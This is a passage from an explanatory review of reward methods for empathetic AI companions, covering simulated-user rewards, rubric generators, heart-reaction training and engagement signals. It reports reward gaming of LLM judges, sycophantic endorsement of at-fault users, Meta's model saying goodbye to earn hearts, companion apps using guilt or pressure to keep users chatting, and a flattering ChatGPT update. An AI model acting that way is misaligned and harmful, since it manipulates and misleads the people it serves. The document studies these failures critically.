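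A deeper problem is that Gemini wrote the critiques, golden replies and reference answers, and then graded the simulated conversations. Echo-N1 may have learned to write replies that Gemini rates as empathetic, and scored well because Gemini was also the grader. Ratings from real people would help to rule this out. *PERM* (2026) presents a different empathy reward model, which scores a reply from the viewpoints of the supporter, the person seeking support and a bystander. In its blinded study, 70% of real users' preferences went to the new method.

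None of the Echo-N1 experiments compares inferred needs with stated preferences. That would require training two companions on the same dialogues, one with labels based on what users said they liked and the other with labels based on what the judge inferred they needed, then having real users assess both. Without this comparison, Echo-N1's success can't confirm the claim that motivated it.

### Inferred and stated preferences on the same data

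In a small experiment at Alibaba, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026, *P-GenRM*) asked OpenAI's o3 to predict which replies PRISM participants had preferred, varying the information it had about each person. In the version with an inferred persona, o3 first described the person and their likely preferences, then scored the replies accordingly.

| Information about the participant | Correct predictions |
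|---|---|
| None | 62.42% |
| Self-description | 63.22% |
| Demographic details | 63.34% |
| Importance ratings for attributes such as factuality | 63.63% |
| Inferred persona | 64.02% |
| Participant's statement of how the AI should behave | 64.24% |
| Inferred persona, statement and importance ratings | 66.17% |

The inferred persona did slightly better than the self-description and slightly worse than the participant's own statement of how an AI should behave. These gaps are too small to rank the three, but combining them worked best, adding 3.75 points to the baseline. That is not much less than the sum of their separate gains, 4.63 points. What people said and what the model inferred therefore seem to have provided partly different information, and a developer who discarded either would lose some of the improvement.

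Zhang, Lin and colleagues later trained a generative reward model that infers a persona for each situation from a person's past choices, then writes weighted criteria for judging replies. On a version of PRISM limited to users whose choices lend themselves to personalisation, it predicted 65.32% of choices, compared with 63.27% for a reward model of the same size trained on everyone's choices. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, the figures were 72.68% and 67.21%.

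During training, the model had to guess from a person's past choices what that person would say they wanted. It earned part of its reward when its analysis covered the preferences the person had actually stated. Dropping that part of the reward lowered accuracy on PRISM by about one point. Echo-N1 takes nearly the opposite approach, treating stated preferences as a source of error.

Another of their comparisons supports the idea that preferences depend on the situation. With o3 as the judge, writing a new persona for each situation gave 63.87% accuracy on PRISM, compared with 58.49% for a fixed persona from an earlier method. The two methods also differ in other ways, and most PRISM conversations weren't about distress. As in the earlier PRISM analyses, the correct answer was the reply someone had chosen, whether or not it met a need.

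### Reading the feelings of real people

Inferring what someone needs in the moment usually starts with working out how they feel. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested how well others can do this in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025). They had 123 people submit 729 of their own social media posts and label the emotions in each post, choosing from 27 emotions plus "neutral". Other people and five language models then tried to identify the same emotions.

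Averaged across emotions, 38% of the models' labels matched ones the author had chosen, and the models found half of the emotions that authors reported. The models scored 0.40 on F1, which combines these two measures and has a maximum of 1. Human annotators of the same age group, gender and race as the author scored 0.32, and other annotators scored 0.28. The human annotators did about as well as the models or better on grief and sadness, which are important for a companion to recognize.

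The models agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, but that didn't make them accurate about what the authors felt. Likewise, the agreement that Kumar and colleagues found between a language model and experts may not mean the model was accurate. The models in the emotion study date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. A public post is also harder to interpret than a private message at the end of a long conversation, and authors may misname their own feelings. Even so, the results are far below the 93.30% that Echo-N1's judge achieved on familiar data.

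Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025) had a similar difficulty with ratings from actual AI users. In *From Measurement to Expertise*, they trained a reward model on 672 conversations to predict how empathetic the user had found the AI. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with the users' ratings, so they accounted for less than a fifth of the variation. The model could see the whole conversation, including the user's reactions, while a companion has to choose its reply before seeing how the user reacts to it.

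Shayegani and colleagues also tried a less ambitious form of inference, in which the companion only has to recognise what kind of conversation it is in. They grouped conversations into four types of task, such as distressing or personal situations and help with writing, and trained a small add-on to the model for each type. The average gap between the empathy users had wanted for a task and the empathy the AI showed fell by 72.66%. However, the researchers measured this with their own reward model, and no users rated the new replies. They set the target amount of empathy using what users had said, before each conversation, that they wanted, so stated preferences were useful here too once sorted by situation.

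Inferring lasting personality traits from conversation isn't much easier. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, tested three language models on 555 interviews about people's recent emotional and social experiences. They concluded that the models still had limited ability to infer people's questionnaire scores, and urged caution in psychological uses. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reported better results when the model could guide the conversation and ask follow-up questions, with correlations with questionnaire scores of 0.38 to 0.58, compared with 0.29 to 0.33 in an earlier study based on Facebook posts. Part of the improvement may be because the model could ask about whatever was unclear. Both studies checked their inferences against self-reports because they had no better standard.

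### When a conversation fits several needs

*HorizonBench* (2026), a benchmark for long-term personalisation, notes that a real conversation never reveals the user's state directly and that the same history can fit several states. Someone who stops mentioning a problem, for example, may have solved it or given up on being understood. Researchers therefore can't establish the correct reply from the history alone. The benchmark avoids this problem by choosing a user's preferences first and generating conversations from them, so the correct answer is known, but only for simulated users.

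Echo-N1's judge writes one profile and reasons from it, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Averaging over several attempts should help. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues combined 16 analyses of the same person, accuracy on PRISM rose from 65.32% to 66.66%, and adding analyses based on eight similar users raised it to 68.06%. With only the analyses based on similar users, accuracy fell to 57.65%, so they were a poor substitute for the person's own history.

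In *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026), the assistant assigns a probability to each of several descriptions of what the user might need and updates those probabilities after every message from a simulated user. Suppose a companion starts with a 50% probability that the user wants comfort and a 50% probability that they want practical help. The user then writes, "But what do I actually say to her?" If people who want practical help are four times as likely to write that as people who want comfort, the probability that the user wants practical help rises to 80%.

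When a user's possible needs seem equally likely, the most useful reply may be a question. Echo-N1's training can't properly reward one, because the companion writes a single reply to a fixed conversation and the user never answers. The judge has to score the question without seeing whether the answer would reveal what the user needs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this setup limits what the companion can learn about longer conversations, and they propose training it with simulated users who respond.

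## Can the reward change as the user's needs change?

Other developers have already trained models on users who respond, although those users are language models too. *RLVER*, a 2025 paper from Tencent by Wang, Ma and colleagues, let the policy hold whole conversations with a simulated user and rewarded it according to the user's simulated emotional state at the end. Later methods score each reply separately, and one of them, CARE, generates new scoring criteria at every turn. These methods let the reward change as the user's needs change during the conversation. But they still require a judgment about what the user needs, which has so far come from a designer, an annotator or another language model.

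### A simulated user whose mood is the reward

RLVER takes its users from a framework that Tencent researchers first built to test language models, described in *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). A language model plays a character with a personality, a recent event to talk about, an open goal and a hidden intention. One character might only want someone to listen, while another wants help analysing a moral dilemma without being judged. A model also writes rules in advance for how the character will react to different kinds of reply.

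After each reply, the simulator reasons through a set series of questions about how the character would take it. It writes down the character's thoughts, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and composes the next message to fit the new mood. In simplified form:

new emotion score = f(character, conversation so far, previous emotion score)

f stands for the language model's reasoning, so nobody can calculate it by hand. The reward is the final score divided by 100, so a conversation ending at 80 gets a reward of 0.8. A sympathetic reply can raise the score of a character who wants to vent and lower the score of one who wants analysis.

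Wang and colleagues call these rewards "verifiable" because each change in the score follows from the character's description and comes with written reasons. This is a weaker sense than in mathematics, because a reader can check that the simulator stayed in character but not that a real person would have felt the same.

Training on 500 scenarios covering eight kinds of user goal raised the average emotion score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 13.3 to 79.2 on the framework's own benchmark. That is about level with the version of GPT-4o used for comparison (79.9). The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The best version wrote out its thoughts before each reply. Without that step, the same training method reached 61.7, and the models tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you".

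However, DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing. On everyday chat, which used the same framework but wasn't part of the model's training, the score rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1.

### Which reply deserves the credit?

A single score for a whole conversation doesn't show which replies helped. If a user ends the conversation calmer, the training rewards a clumsy second reply along with the good sixth one. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from NatureSelect, instead scores each reply by how much it reduces the user's unmet needs.

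They adapted the simulated users from *EMPA*, another NatureSelect project. Its scenarios start from long conversations held by a paid team. A language model turns these conversations into characters with memories, a current crisis and a threshold for accepting support. *EMPA* includes the threshold because ordinary simulated users tend to be too cooperative. Each character starts with separate needs for cognitive, affective and proactive empathy, and a judge updates all three after every reply.

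MICA treats the three unmet needs as coordinates x, y and z, and measures the distance to the point where all of them are zero:

distance = √(x² + y² + z²)

reward = distance before the reply − distance after it

The reward formula stays the same, but the kind of reply it rewards most changes as the user's needs change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user starts with a cognitive need of 3, an affective need of 4 and no proactive need, so the distance is 5. A reply that reduces the affective need by 1 earns 0.76, while one that reduces the cognitive need by 1 earns 0.53. Once the affective need has reached zero, reducing the cognitive need by 1 earns 1. If the judge counts more sympathy at that point as overshooting the affective need by 1, it earns −0.16.

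MICA combines this immediate reward with later progress in the conversation, so a reply can also earn credit for contributing to that progress. The method raised Qwen3-32B's score on EMPA from 68.9 to 84.2, compared with 73.6 when the same model learned from one score per conversation. The model gained only 1.7 points on each of two other tests of emotional intelligence, which didn't use its training environment.

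### A new rubric at every turn

In CARE, short for Context-Adaptive Rubric Evolution, Huang and colleagues change the scoring criteria themselves. Before the companion replies, a second model called the generator reads the conversation and writes a rubric for the next reply. The rubric gives weights to cognitive, affective and proactive empathy, and lists specific criteria under each. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Another language model then scores the reply on every criterion, and the reward is

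reward = (w_cog × S_cog) + (w_aff × S_aff) + (w_pro × S_pro)

where each w is a weight and each S is the average score on that dimension's criteria. All the candidate replies at one turn face the same rubric, and the next turn gets a new one.

Huang and colleagues first trained the generator on 1,500 example rubrics. They built these from two collections of emotional-support conversations that label the strategies in each reply, such as validation or advice. They assigned every strategy to one of the three dimensions, then gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro the actual reply and its labels for each turn and had it write a rubric. Two other models checked the rubrics.

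The next stage used 2,800 pairs of replies. Several strong language models continued real users' conversations, and three annotators judged each pair. The generator then learned by reinforcement to write rubrics that favoured the annotators' choices:

generator reward = preference + 0.1 × priority + 0.3 × format

The preference term compares the two replies criterion by criterion. For each one, it calculates

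tanh((preferred reply's score − rejected reply's score) / 0.7)

and it then averages the results within each dimension and applies the weights. The tanh function keeps every value between −1 and 1, which stops one enormous gap from outweighing everything else. A lead of 0.7 on a criterion counts as 0.76.

The priority term measures how well the weights match the strategies in the preferred reply. It starts at 1 and loses 0.5 if the dimension with the most strategies doesn't get the highest weight. It loses another 0.5 if a dimension with no strategies gets a higher weight than one that has some. The format term is 1 if the rubric is laid out correctly and 0 otherwise.

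### One conversation, three rubrics

The example below is about the user with the botched client report. The conversation and reply scores are invented, but the weights come from three unrelated cases that Huang and colleagues published, about a parent blaming themselves for a son's withdrawal, a possible breakup and a leaking pipe.

| User's message | Cognitive | Affective | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
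| "I've ruined the report and my manager's furious. I feel sick." | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| "I don't get why they're this angry about one table." | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| "OK. So what do I say at nine?" | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The companion has three possible replies:

- Sympathy: "That's horrible. Of course you feel sick." It scores 0.4 for cognitive empathy, 0.9 for affective and 0.1 for proactive.
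- Explanation: "Maybe it's how they found out that stings, more than the mistake." It scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3.
- Plan: "Start with what went wrong, then say how you'll fix it." It scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9.

After the first message, sympathy earns

(0.30 × 0.4) + (0.45 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.55

The same calculation gives the other rewards.

| Reply | First turn | Second turn | Third turn | Equal weights |
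|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | **0.55** | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Explanation | 0.53 | **0.58** | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Plan | 0.51 | 0.53 | **0.63** | **0.57** |

Each reply wins once. With equal weights, the plan would win every time, including when the user has only just said they feel sick.

Sympathy wins the first turn by less than 0.03, but GRPO scales each lead by the spread of rewards in the group, so even a narrow win can strongly affect training. Sympathy gets +1.31 in the first turn, slightly more than the +1.24 the plan gets for its much clearer win in the third. Moving 0.05 of the weight from affective to proactive empathy would make the plan win the first turn instead, so a small mistake in the generator's weights can change which response training favors.

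The example leaves out half of the method, because CARE also rewrites the criteria at each turn, so the same reply's scores would change too. That half seems to matter more. When Huang and colleagues removed parts of the method and trained new policies, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave them these scores on SentientBench, the benchmark of simulated users that RLVER also used:

| Rubric used in training | Score |
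|---|---|
| From the generator before it learned from human preferences | 28.21 |
| Changing weights, fixed criteria | 41.62 |
| Equal weights, changing criteria | 64.20 |
| Changing weights and criteria | 91.41 |

A developer who could adapt only one thing would do better to have the companion ask a specific question about this user's manager than to fine-tune its balance of sympathy and advice.

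### How much depends on the judge

Huang and colleagues put CARE's reward into the training procedures of both RLVER and MICA, using the same small Qwen model for every method. They ran each benchmark with three different language models as judges. These are the results on EMPA's overall index, which combines how far the simulated user progressed with how efficient and steady the progress was:

| Judge | Untrained model | RLVER | MICA | RLVER with CARE |
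|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.38 | 26.05 | 52.10 | 95.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.95 | 14.65 | 28.11 | 83.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22.97 | 19.19 | 25.42 | 38.44 |

CARE came first under every judge, so its advantage over the other methods looks fairly secure, but the size of that advantage is uncertain. With Gemini as judge, its score is nearly triple the strongest earlier method's 28.11, and the companion appears to have almost mastered the test. With GPT-5.5, it gains 13 points but still does badly. The highest score comes from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A smaller model from the same family, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored the replies during training, which could have helped because a policy trained to score well with one model may also score well with related models.

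SentientBench has a similar problem. CARE's average emotion score was above 91 with all three judges, but its success rate was 88% with Gemini as the judge and 30% with GPT-5.5.

On EQ-Bench 3, a test that combines role-play with analysis of conversations, all three judges agreed that CARE's replies were less warm than MICA's, even though they gave CARE the higher overall score. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, MICA scored 10.56 for warmth and CARE scored 7.78. A companion's users might notice the lower warmth before they notice better reasoning.

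Results for older methods show that a single benchmark is weak evidence of empathy. PERM, which real users preferred in its own blinded study, scored about the same as the untrained model on SentientBench with DeepSeek as judge. Kardia-R1, which also learned from a rubric, did better than the untrained model on that benchmark but much worse on EQ-Bench 3. Either the tests measure different things or some of them measure empathy poorly.

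Fifteen annotators with backgrounds in psychology also preferred CARE. Each read 30 of 50 conversations and compared anonymous replies from CARE, MICA and RLVER. Excluding ties, they chose CARE 51.5% of the time, RLVER 24.6% and MICA 23.9%. This is better evidence than another language model's score, but the annotators judged single replies to other people's problems.

### Whose idea of the need?

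CARE's preference labels have the same limitation. Echo-N1's developers avoided human graders because they expected them to drift towards their own tastes, but CARE relies on human graders to teach its generator what a user needs. A majority vote among three people filters out one person's peculiar taste but not a taste they share, such as a calm reader's idea of what a kind reply to an upset person sounds like.

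Before the generator learned from the annotators' choices, it gave cognitive empathy the most weight at nearly every turn and for nearly every emotion. Afterwards, it gave affective empathy the most weight early in conversations and when users expressed negative emotions. Cognitive empathy overtook affective empathy at around the eighth turn, and the weight on proactive empathy stayed small. The change may reflect what distressed people need, or it may reflect the preference Batenburg and Das found for comforting replies, even ones that don't reduce distress. CARE's data can't distinguish these explanations because nobody asked the original users which reply would have helped.

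The priority term also assumes that the strategies in the winning reply show what the user needs. If annotators prefer a reply for its one excellent suggestion, but the reply also validates the user's feelings three times, the term favours a rubric that gives affective empathy the highest weight. Huang and colleagues gave this term a small weight, but removing it reduced the generator's accuracy, so it seems to help predict what annotators like.

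The generator doesn't reliably predict even annotators' choices. On 166 pairs of replies it hadn't seen, its rubrics favoured the preferred reply 59.4% of the time and the rejected one 29.1%, with ties in the rest. For the untrained generator, the figures were 49.3% and 36.8%. Surprisingly, a companion trained with this reward can still score above 90 with simulated users. Possible reasons are that errors in different conversations partly cancel out and that simulated users are easier to please than people.

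### Do simulated users feel what people would feel?

The correlations offered as evidence for RLVER's emotion scores mostly show that DeepSeek-V3 is consistent with itself. Zhang, Ma and colleagues report that the scores correlate at 0.82 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the quality of a helping relationship, and at 0.79 with ratings of how empathetic the conversation was. No person filled in the questionnaire. DeepSeek-V3 played the simulated users, then rated their written thoughts and the conversations.

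Replacing the simulator with GPT-4o or Gemini gave similar rankings of the companions, with correlations of 0.84 or more. This rules out some quirks of a single model as the cause of the rankings, but different language models may make the same mistakes about what comforts people.

In one check with people, Zhang, Ma and colleagues had four annotators read 100 conversations, along with the information the simulator had about the character, and say whether the character's mood should rise or fall. The simulator's results matched each annotator's 85.3% of the time on average, while the annotators agreed with one another 78.5% of the time. The simulator's mood changes are therefore about as sensible as a human reader's judgments based on the same information.

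Its script is harder to test. The annotators knew the character's hidden intention, which a companion never knows about a real user, and they judged only the direction of the change. None of these studies compares a simulated emotion score with what a real person reported feeling after the same reply. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by asking volunteers to rate their mood after each message, giving a simulator the volunteers' descriptions of themselves and their problem, and checking whether the two sets of scores moved together. They might not, given how poorly models identified the emotions in people's own social media posts.

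Until someone does this, the designer's theory of distress determines what the policy learns. *EIBench* (2026), another benchmark with simulated users, is unusually explicit about its theory. It instructs the simulator that when anger is above 60 out of 100, "vague niceties" should earn less credit, and only concrete content about the user's situation can reduce the anger. CARE's generator usually gives affective empathy the most weight when users express negative emotions. A reply can be both specific and accepting, but when the two compete, these systems could teach a companion to respond to the same angry user in opposite ways.

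Wang and colleagues found that training with more demanding simulated users didn't always produce better companions, and that moderately demanding ones could work better.

### Better moods without better tracking

A policy that has learned to follow a user's changing needs should also have become better at recognizing the user's state. Deeraj S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can You Break RLVER?* with simulated users who manipulate, escalate or demand unconditional validation. They ran 480 conversations with RLVER-trained and untrained models, and measured separately how well a model improved the user's emotional state and how well it tracked that state.

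In simulated conversations, the best RLVER model had a final score of 0.963, against 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size. None of its conversations collapsed, and it detected hidden intentions 47% more often. But its score for tracking the user's emotions was not significantly different from the untrained model's (p = 0.650).

This doesn't prove that the policy ignores the user. The test measured only observable tracking, a real improvement may have been too small to detect, and the better detection of hidden intentions suggests some gain in understanding. But the result is also consistent with the policy having learned a manner that soothes most of the simulated users most of the time. Deeraj S K and colleagues limit the finding to this family of simulators and draw no conclusion about the model's internal understanding.

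One conversation in *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026) shows how agreeing with the user can fail. An RLVER-trained model endorsed a user's hostile account of a conflict, and the simulated emotion score fell to 10. The untrained model, which kept repeating general relationship advice, ended at 45. A newly trained model identified the user's wish for recognition of their creative work and reached 98. Agreement scored poorly here because the designers had given the simulated user a need that agreement didn't meet.

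### When some users want only to hear they are right

Other characters, 24.6% of RLVER's training set, reward agreement because they have a hidden wish to be told that they weren't to blame. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked whether a policy trained on this mixture of characters learns to validate only those users or becomes more likely to validate everyone.

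The researchers trained copies of the same model, varying the share of validation-seeking users from none to half. They then showed each copy 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged half of the posters to be at fault. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster they weren't in the wrong and didn't mention any fault of theirs.

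The untrained model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault, and training without validation-seeking users left this rate almost unchanged. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seeking users in the training mixture raised it by 3 to 4 points. The trained model could still distinguish posters at fault from the others about as well as before, but it endorsed both groups more readily.

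Asking for honesty didn't help much. Across the models trained with a quarter or half validation-seekers, endorsement of posters at fault rose by 13 points when the posters made no request, and by 11 when they asked the model to say directly if they were in the wrong. Training the models to meet some simulated users' need for validation had made them more validating even towards people who asked for the opposite.

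This was probably because the policy couldn't tell the users apart. An opening message was a poor guide to what the user privately wanted, so the policy learned a compromise that scored well on average. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the policy learned to distinguish users by goal rather than by fault. It endorsed validation-seekers at least 96% of the time whether or not they were at fault, and became less willing to endorse at-fault posters who had other goals.

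Released models show a similar pattern. When posters who were at fault asked for honesty, five of the six usable models endorsed them more often than their starting models did. For Kardia-R1, the rate rose from 30% to 64%. These models also differ from their starting models in training data and method, so the mixture of users may not explain every case. Ordinary tests of empathy and sycophancy didn't reveal the change in the models that Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained themselves.

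CARE's generator never sees the character's hidden intention, but that may not be enough to avoid the problem. Zhang, Xie and colleagues replaced the emotion score with a general rating of the conversation, from a model that also didn't know the user's goal, and most of the effect remained. The rating model could still read the user's messages, and a user who has just heard what they wanted sounds pleased. CARE's generator reads those messages too, but nobody seems to have tested whether its rubrics give the companion the same preference.

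## Are users' reactions and behaviour a better guide than their words?

Developers can learn how people respond to a companion from real users instead of simulated ones. Users react constantly: they tap a heart, complain, keep talking, leave and come back. Researchers use the term implicit feedback for signals that users give without being asked to evaluate a reply, such as a follow-up message or a return visit. Some also include a heart or thumbs-up.

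An advantage of these signals over a settings page is that a reaction at midnight reflects the user's mood at the time, so users don't have to predict how they will feel. Behaviour also predicts later behaviour fairly well. Ellis and Huang found that people's earlier lottery choices predicted their later ones better than their written instructions did. It is harder to tell whether behaviour shows what helped someone, and companies that have trained models on it have had mixed results.

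### Training on heart reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta trained versions of its chatbot, Meta AI, to earn heart reactions. Users leave a heart by holding down on a message and choosing the emoji, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were correlated with users returning. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up. The analysis controlled for first-day use, but contented people may simply be more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

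Han and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict whether a reply will get a heart. They used 1 million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. Because hearts are rare, they oversampled examples with hearts until these made up 10% of the data. To test the model, they used it to score ten candidate chatbots on the same 10,000 prompts. The chatbots' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions when real users tried each one.

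They then trained a large Llama model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. The helpfulness and safety rewards had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts varied between versions. Meta randomly assigned real users to these versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
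| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Since hearts are rare, a 28% increase means about 280 more per million replies. The smaller gain is also quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 19%.

The most visible change was a more positive and "bubbly" tone, with more exclamation marks, though replies stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In one example, a user says their day is going badly. The original model invites them to talk and asks what's on their mind. The higher-scoring reply also invites them to talk, but it leaves out the closing question, adds that tough times are temporary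 and introduces a list of resources.

This happened because people often leave a heart when they end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one, so the policy learned to say goodbye. The version with the most weight on hearts did so even when nobody was leaving, with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly.

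The reward model still predicted hearts reasonably well after this training. Its average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two versions, while hearts actually rose by 9.7% and 28%. The main problem was that users gave hearts for cheerfulness and farewells as well as for help. Training on hearts could therefore easily produce the same enthusiastic replies to Zhang and colleagues' stressed user as training on stated preferences.

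### When style earns more hearts than help

A missing heart is hard to interpret. A user who takes the companion's advice and goes to write to their manager leaves no heart, and neither does one who found the reply useless, so the reward model gets the same label, 0, for both. It can still learn something about what users need if helpful replies get hearts more often, but the difference has to be large enough to outweigh the effect of style on who leaves a heart.

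The earlier invented example, in which 80% of stressful turns call for a calm reply, gives a sense of how large. Let h be the chance that a calm reply gets a heart when it doesn't meet the user's need. Meeting the need multiplies that chance by k, and being expressive multiplies it by m. If the reward model can tell that a turn is stressful but not which of these users need calm, the average chances in a stressful turn are

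calm reply: h × (0.8k + 0.2)

expressive reply: h × m × (0.2k + 0.8)

Suppose expressive style doubles the chance of a heart, as "bye" did in Meta's data. The calm reply then gets the higher reward only if meeting the user's need multiplies the chance by more than 3.5. If style triples the chance, meeting the need must multiply it by more than 11, and if style quadruples it, no multiplier is high enough. A reward model could therefore predict hearts perfectly and still score the wrong reply higher. If the conversation showed that this user needed calm, meeting the need would only have to raise the chance by more than style does.

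Adding other rewards limits the damage but doesn't remove it. Han and colleagues suggest that hearts could count only when a reply already scores well for helpfulness. In their experiment, they mixed the rewards, so training could increase hearts while making replies somewhat less helpful. They also found that the heart model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, so they recommend using it only alongside other checks.

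### What conversation length and follow-up messages can hide

Hearts are one of several signals in a companion's logs, and each has its own blind spot.

| Signal | What it can show | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Rating or reaction | The user liked the reply at the time | Whether the reply helped, and what silent users thought |
| Follow-up message | The user had to repeat or correct something | Whether strong feelings concern the reply or the user's life |
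| Conversation length | Something kept the user there | What it was |
| Return visit | The user had a reason to come back | Whether the reason was a good experience or an unsolved problem |

The length of a conversation doesn't show whether the companion helped. Suppose the user with the botched client report talks to it from 11 pm to 12.30 am, over 60 messages. They may have calmed down within 15 minutes and stayed for the company. Or the companion may have kept misunderstanding what they wanted to ask their manager in an email, so that they had to explain it four times. Or they may have said good night at 11.40 but stayed because the companion replied that it had something to tell them. The log would show 90 minutes in each case. A visit the next evening wouldn't show that the companion had helped either, because the user might return only to finish the email.

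The user's next message is more informative because it can contain a correction. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) turned such messages into a reward using keywords. Words such as "incorrect" and "redo" count as −1, while words such as "thanks" and "continue" count for up to +1. If the user changes the subject, the reward shrinks, because it is less clear what they thought of the last reply.

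Hao and colleagues used this reward to learn which of a user's remembered preferences an assistant should look up for each request. But a user might be annoyed by a wrong answer even though the assistant remembered the right preference. They therefore scaled each lesson by a number g, their estimate of how much the memory was to blame:

strength of update = g × (reward − user's average reward)

If the user's average is 0.2 and they write "incorrect", the bracket equals −1.2. If the assistant found no relevant memory, g is 0.9 and the strength is −1.08. If it found one, the fault probably lay elsewhere, so g is 0.2 and the strength is −0.24. The learned picture of each user drifted badly without this adjustment. The assistant that used it solved about as many problems as a strong alternative and needed less effort from users.

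Those users were simulated, and their tasks involved mathematics and code, where "incorrect" nearly always refers to the answer. In a companion's conversations, "I got it all wrong" may refer to the user's day, and "thanks" can be a polite way to end a chat that didn't help. A keyword list would count "thanks, I guess" as praise. A language model could interpret these messages better, but it would have to infer what the user meant, which is open to the same errors as inferring needs from a conversation.

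### Staying after saying goodbye

Some companions respond to a goodbye in ways that make people stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of chats, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one. Developers can therefore often detect when a user wants to leave.

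De Freitas and colleagues then tested six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The companion used guilt, curiosity or pressure to delay the exit in 59% of conversations on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and none on Flourish, a wellbeing app. The test can't show whether training for engagement caused this. Most of these apps earn more when people stay longer, but a developer may instead have written such replies into a character's instructions, or the model may have learned them from clingy characters in fiction.

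De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people by having 1,161 adults talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
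|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Objects that it's too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than an ordinary goodbye, but enjoyment didn't explain the difference. Curiosity explained it when the companion promised one more thing, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent in response to all five tactics. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to go, and 43% replied politely, sometimes reassuring the companion as they tried to leave. A developer who rewarded the number of messages would count all these conversations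 as successes.

The participants said goodbye when the experiment told them to, so some may have been happy to carry on, and the extra time was at most about a minute and a half. Even so, rewarding time would clearly favour replies that stop people leaving. This is the opposite of the error in Meta's experiment, where rewarding hearts produced a model that ended conversations too soon, because hearts come at the end of a conversation.

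Rewarding return visits might correct some of these mistakes, since people who read the begging and grabbing replies said they would be more likely to stop using the app. But the promise of one more thing, which kept people longest, had no detectable effect on whether they said they would leave for good. If these answers about an imaginary app are any guide, a reward for return visits would discourage begging and grabbing but not the most effective tactic.

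### Replies that users like and come back for

In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT and withdrew the update a few days later, although user ratings and return visits had both favoured it. The new version of GPT-4o flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Its training included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting such behaviour.

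Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. They were also more likely to return daily, according to four employees interviewed for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. OpenAI released it anyway, and its most vocal users immediately complained about the flattery.

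People's complaints about the model therefore revealed a problem that their ratings and visits did not show. The complaints may not have represented everyone, and many people who gave a thumbs-up may have been happy with the model. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much the new reward contributed to the problem. But the two behavioural measures, ratings and visits, agreed, and a developer who took that agreement as confirmation that the model was good would have released it, as OpenAI did.

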